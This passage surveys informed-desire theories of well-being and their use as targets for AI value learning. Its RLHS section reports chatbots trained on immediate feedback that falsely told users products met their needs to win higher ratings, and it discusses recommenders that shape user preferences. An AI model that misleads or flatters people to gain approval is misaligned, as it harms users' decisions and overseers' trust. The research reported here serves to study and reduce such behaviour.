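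Connie Rosati made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates the argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Griffin had found a similar difficulty in Harsanyi, whose judge also loses the means of preferring anything.

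Rosati also argues that, even if such an adviser could exist, the person might have no reason to listen to it. For example, a woman who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. Her informed self would need that empathy, and might then want her to stop. But she may care no more about what that self wants than a person who hates chocolate cares what an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would order. Rosati assumes that a person's good must connect with something the person cares about.

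Railton had tried to narrow the gap between the informed self and the actual person by asking what the informed self would want the actual person to want, given that person's situation. On this view, a labourer who knows no mathematics need not take up theorem-proving just because an educated version of him would enjoy it. Shemmer replies that the informed self then needs some standard for adapting its wishes to someone so different. Describing the informed self as benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence aims at the actual person's well-being, which the theory was meant to define.

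Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Gwern argues that Sobel requires the informed self never to make a mistake, which is more than we ask of judges in any other moral theory. One commenter on Gwern's post adds that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. It seems reasonable for a theory of well-being to allow this.

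Griffin avoids much of this criticism because he never required full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about the options, and that Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. On Griffin's account, a person's desire to learn the cello can count as informed even if they haven't lived every possible life.

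Griffin still needs a ranking of informed desires, however, and the problem of comparison returns when someone must choose between a life of accomplishment and a life of easy enjoyment. In the 1991 essay, he says that we compare only certain aspects of such lives. He thinks we can see without much imagination that short-term pleasures are not what makes a life go best. This is a plausible reply to Sobel, but it works only for someone who already knows which aspects matter, so Griffin is again relying on the list.

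Rosati's question about authority is harder for Griffin to answer. His account requires insight as well as facts, and the blunt woman may be unable to gain insight into friendship without becoming more empathetic. Griffin can reply that she would care if she understood, because understanding already involves desire. That may be true of the woman she would become, but Rosati is asking why the woman as she is now should accept the judgement of that more empathetic woman.

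### Whether desires need to be informed at all

Another objection is that if desires make things valuable, there seems to be no reason to improve those desires. The philosopher David Enoch compares desires to a watch in a 2005 passage that appears in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*. We check a watch's batteries because the correct time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be no reason to check. Griffin has a good answer, since he thinks people can be right or wrong about the nature of what they want, but it is a much better answer for someone who has abandoned the taste model.

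Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends basing well-being on people's actual desires. Theorists usually idealize desires to discount those that rest on false beliefs and to add those that people lack only because they don't know enough. Murphy argues that neither is a good reason to abandon the simple theory.

Heathwood showed in 2005 how the simple theory could handle a case that seems to require idealization, in which a thirsty man wants to drink from a river he doesn't know is polluted. If we compare his life with and without the drink only for the first few minutes, before any illness, he is better off having drunk. But the illness later frustrates many of his other desires, so drinking is bad for him overall, and the theory implies this without appeal to what he would have wanted if informed.

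For this to work, Heathwood counts only basic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake. He also requires that the person still want the thing when they get it. If someone buys a gadget after watching an advertisement and no longer wants it when it arrives, getting it does not benefit them. This deals with Sidgwick's "dust and ashes" without requiring the person to predict perfectly how getting the thing will turn out.

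Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, still rejects idealization but now counts only desires in which a person is genuinely attracted to something, not merely disposed to pursue it. One of his cases is Warren Quinn's man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. Nothing about this appeals to him, so turning on radios does him no good. Parfit's addict may likewise be driven to the drug each morning without finding it appealing.

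The distinction also helps with self-sacrifice. If you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, you might say you are full so that your friend will take it. You do what you most want in the sense that you choose it and would choose it again. But you were attracted to the pizza, so Heathwood can say that you gave something up. By this time he also doubted that only basic desires count toward well-being. A father who longs to see top marks on his son's report card may want them only for what they indicate, yet seeing them still seems good for him.

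Attraction has a place in Griffin's account too, because it starts the easy-going person thinking about accomplishment. With better understanding, he may then confirm the attraction or find that what attracted him has little value. Heathwood does not require attraction to pass this test. On his theory, if the grass-counter is truly drawn to counting grass, then counting it is good for him.

The two philosophers are closer on ignorance. The orphan raised as a monk cannot want a cook's life because he has no conception of it. Heathwood can still say that leaving would be better for the orphan, by counting the desires he would form and satisfy afterward, so the case need not be a reason to idealize, though it looks like one. The grass-counter's case is harder to settle, because he already knows what he is doing and gets what he wants.

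## Informed preferences as a goal for AI value learning

In a record of choices, the thirsty man at the polluted river and the grass-counter look much the same, because each reliably picks one thing over another. The record doesn't show that only the thirsty man lacks a fact, so a system that learns values from behaviour has to find that out in some other way.

### From choices to a reward function

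Value learning usually represents what someone wants as a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to what they want more. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain someone's observed behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, then train the chatbot to give answers that score well.

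Both methods need an assumption about how wants lead to choices. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common one is Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of a choice *c* grows exponentially with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

The number β represents how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as it rises they come closer to always choosing the best option.

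Suppose someone who can have cherry pie or fruit takes the pie 90% of the time. The odds are nine to one, so if β is 1, the utility gap is ln 9, or about 2.2 in favour of pie. If β is 2, the same choices imply a gap of 1.1. If β is −1, meaning the person tends to pick what they want less, they imply a gap of 2.2 in favour of fruit. We can't rule out this last reading from the choices alone, even though it is absurd.

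Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, even if it just ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the system knows what the person would do in every situation.

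When many theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether simplicity would pick out the right description of a person. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Three absurd descriptions are close to the simplest possible. In the first, the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. In the second, they want exactly what they do and never make a mistake. In the third, they want the opposite and are always mistaken. A program can build any of these from the person's behaviour in a few extra steps. A reasonable description has to include far more, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

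The claim that reasonable descriptions are more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. But even without that conjecture, simplicity can't single out a reasonable description, because reversing both the wants and the planner gives another description that is about equally simple and fits the behavior just as well.

People nevertheless constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they think a value-learning system will need some too.

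Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A system could then attribute many mistakes to those limits and give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. It would associate people's preferences with how they would act if they were more reflective and informed. The system would therefore already be idealizing preferences when it interprets the evidence, before anyone has decided what it should aim at.

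### Aiming at what people would want

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed an idealized target called coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to who they wish to be. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition, explains that extrapolating what someone wants means giving them more knowledge, more arguments and a better understanding of themselves. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and the juice is poisoned, bringing it does not help them. Similarly, someone set on revenge against the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.

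The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people. Nearly everyone would presumably still want to avoid being killed by a machine, however much they learned, so the system should prevent that. People might never agree on pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. Yudkowsky meant this as a goal for an extremely advanced system whose builders were confident they could align it, and according to Arbital, it shouldn't be tried on a first attempt.

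The proposal adds arguments and self-knowledge to Brandt's facts, but shares his aim of not deciding beforehand what is worth wanting. Arbital argues that any handwritten list of goods will leave something out, and that the ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle. Griffin's list of five goods is open to the same objection. But Arbital concedes that even the phrase "know more" seems value-laden, so the proposal may not avoid value judgements as completely as its supporters hoped.

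Sobel's doubts about an adviser who has lived every possible life apply here too. Defenders of extrapolated volition reply that a system could model many versions of a person, each informed about different lives, and let them decide as a parliament would. They add that a system needs only a good approximation of what is good for someone, whereas a philosophical theory has to define it. The second reply seems stronger to me, because a parliament's decisions depend partly on its rules.

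Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treated idealization as one option among several. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, compared six things that an AI system could follow:

- the user's literal instructions
- the intentions behind those instructions
- the preferences that the user's behaviour reveals
- the preferences the user would have if rational and informed
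- the user's interests or well-being
- moral values, as an individual or a society defines them

An AI that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they meant, as happened with King Midas's wish, and people's intentions can be misinformed. Satisfying revealed preferences can also do harm, because people choose things that harm them and some want to harm others. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want very little, so a system that satisfied their preferences would help to keep them deprived.

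Gabriel sees informed preferences as an improvement but makes two objections. The first is that a system must apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. That is true, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that inferring any preference from behaviour requires assumptions that the behaviour cannot supply, so it is hard to count this objection against informed preferences in particular.

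His second and more serious objection, which follows Hume, is that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while still wanting to harm themselves or others. Some philosophers answer that reason also rules out worthless ends, such as Gabriel's example of counting blades of grass, but he thinks this stronger idea of rationality is too contested to build on. He finds more agreement about the core elements of well-being, such as health, education, autonomy and social relationships, though he argues that a system also needs moral principles to settle conflicts between people.

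This is close to Griffin's path from informed desires to a list of goods. But neither Gabriel nor Armstrong and Mindermann cite Griffin, so applying his account to value learning is this report's inference from the similarity of the problems.

### What a missing fact can change

Now suppose the person who likes cherry pie is allergic to cherries and doesn't know it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have well-being, uses this case and credits it to Heathwood's 2016 survey. The numbers here are still invented.

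Suppose the person assumed a 1% risk of a reaction that would lower their utility by 10 units. The expected loss was 0.1, so an observed gap of 2.2 means that they prefer the taste of the pie by about 2.3. Once they know that the reaction is certain, they subtract the full 10 units, and the gap becomes −7.7. If their choices stayed equally noisy, they would take the pie about once in 2,200 times.

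The figure of 10 did not come from the person's choices. If the reaction were only an itch that subtracted 2 units, the same 90% would give an informed gap of 0.2 in favour of pie, and the informed person would still choose it slightly more often than not. To find out how bad the reaction is, the system needs other evidence, such as medical knowledge or the person's answer to a question.

The same correction doesn't change the grass-counter's preference, because he has no false belief to replace. Griffin's standard depends on whether he formed the desire by appreciating something about its object. A system can't judge that without some view of what there is to appreciate in counting grass, and if its designers supply the view, they are partly deciding what their users should want.

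That raises the question of paternalism, although having a view about someone's good is different from imposing it. A system could judge that counting grass does the man no good and still help him count, but its suggestions and omissions would influence him. Griffin advises governments to rely mostly on goods that everyone recognizes. His advice seems to apply to a widely used chatbot too, because its reach resembles a government's, even if it has as much information about some users as a friend would.

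### Feedback after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *RLHS* whether better-informed feedback produces a better chatbot. In ordinary RLHF, people often rate an answer before they have seen the results of following it. Their rating then depends on how they expect things to turn out, and the chatbot can raise it by making them too optimistic. For example, a shopper may be delighted with advice about a television, then find that it lacks the feature they needed.

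Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The simulation does not treat a chatbot's claims about a product as evidence, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot cannot skew the errors in its own favour.

The researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger Llama model played the user, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback, so no human preferences went into the training. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell. When a customer needed 8K resolution and no television on offer had it, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

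They then recruited 200 people online for a shopping task with ten scenarios, assigning ten people to each chatbot in each scenario. Every participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about products whose features were hidden, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers scored each outcome −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

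| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots' first ratings barely differ, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is good evidence that approval given without knowing the consequences can be a poor training target, at least where the consequences are easy to check.

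The experiment did not test appreciation in Griffin's sense. Participants were told what they needed, and nobody asked whether an 8K television was worth wanting. Someone who wants to count blades of grass would presumably be just as satisfied in hindsight with an accurate counting device. Testing appreciation would mean helping people understand an unfamiliar good, such as a kind of accomplishment, and then judging whether their new preferences were better rather than just different, which product specifications could not settle.

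### Preferences that AI helps to form

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closer to what Griffin meant by appreciation. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. A bare preference only ranks one option above another, whereas concepts such as beauty, humour and health both describe a thing and evaluate it. They suggest modelling a decision in stages, in which a person evaluates the options using several such concepts, weighs the results against each other where possible, and then acts. Sometimes the weighing gives no answer, as when someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom.

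A system built on this model could represent why someone wants a thing, which Griffin's account requires and a single utility number leaves out. But the person's reasons might still not be good ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend informed preferences as a target where possible, but for general-purpose systems they prefer standards that the people affected would negotiate for a social role, such as that of a good assistant.

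A further difficulty is that AI systems change what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give the example of a recommender system that promotes short, stimulating content and may gradually reduce people's interest in anything longer. If the system then measured their preferences, the results would favor the content it had been promoting.

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on this influence. A system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and should not shift their preferences too far or too fast compared with some baseline. People should also be able to endorse the whole course of events when they look back on it. This last condition is weak on its own, because people looking back have preferences that the system helped to produce. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the first two limits.

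Griffin's definition helps here because it concerns how a desire is formed. A taste instilled by a recommender system may persist even when the person knows every relevant fact, as the grass-counter's desire does, without coming from any appreciation of its object. Limits on the size and speed of change do not separate such tastes from desires that do come from appreciation. Meeting an accomplished person may change someone's ambitions quickly and for the better, while a slow drift towards worthless entertainment could stay within the limits. Kanwal and Tran partly allow for this by suggesting a human tutor as the baseline in education, but someone still has to judge what good tutoring is.

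*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) makes human flourishing an explicit goal. The team, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, observes that users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. They draw on several theories of well-being without choosing between them. Their examples of objective goods are meaningful relationships, autonomy, significant accomplishments and deep understanding, a list very close to Griffin's.

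They also worry about paternalism. Unlike Yudkowsky, they do not assume that people's ideas of flourishing would converge, and they want users and communities to decide what a system pursues. Some people could choose a system that only follows instructions, while others could choose one that supports their long-term development. This protects autonomy, but the preference behind that choice may itself be poorly informed. It probably helps that people can choose at leisure rather than at a moment when flattery is available.

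### The case for doing what people ask

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives expressed wishes a central place. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, announcing the 29 October 2026 revision, OpenAI says that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries it sets and subject to human oversight, and should treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value.

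There is a good case for having AI systems follow people's instructions instead of acting on what they would want if better informed. People usually know things about their own circumstances that a system does not, and they can convey them through instructions. Mistakes are also easier to correct, because a user who gets the wrong result can say so. A system acting on the user's informed preferences can dismiss the complaint as more evidence that the user is poorly informed. Autonomy is also one of the goods on Griffin's own list, so overriding people's wishes harms their well-being in that respect even when the system is right about everything else.

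A system that follows instructions still assumes that people's words are a good guide to their values. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a much more modest one than a theory of what is worth wanting. The word "ordinarily" allows for cases like the cherry pie. If someone with an undisclosed allergy in their medical records asks for a recipe, a system with access to those records can tell them about the allergy and let them decide. That gives them most of the benefit expected from an informed-preference target, without the system guessing what they would have chosen.

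The case for informed preferences as a goal is weakest when the system has helped to create the preference. If a recommender has made someone crave certain videos, their request for another hour of them is clear, and telling them more facts about the videos may not change it.
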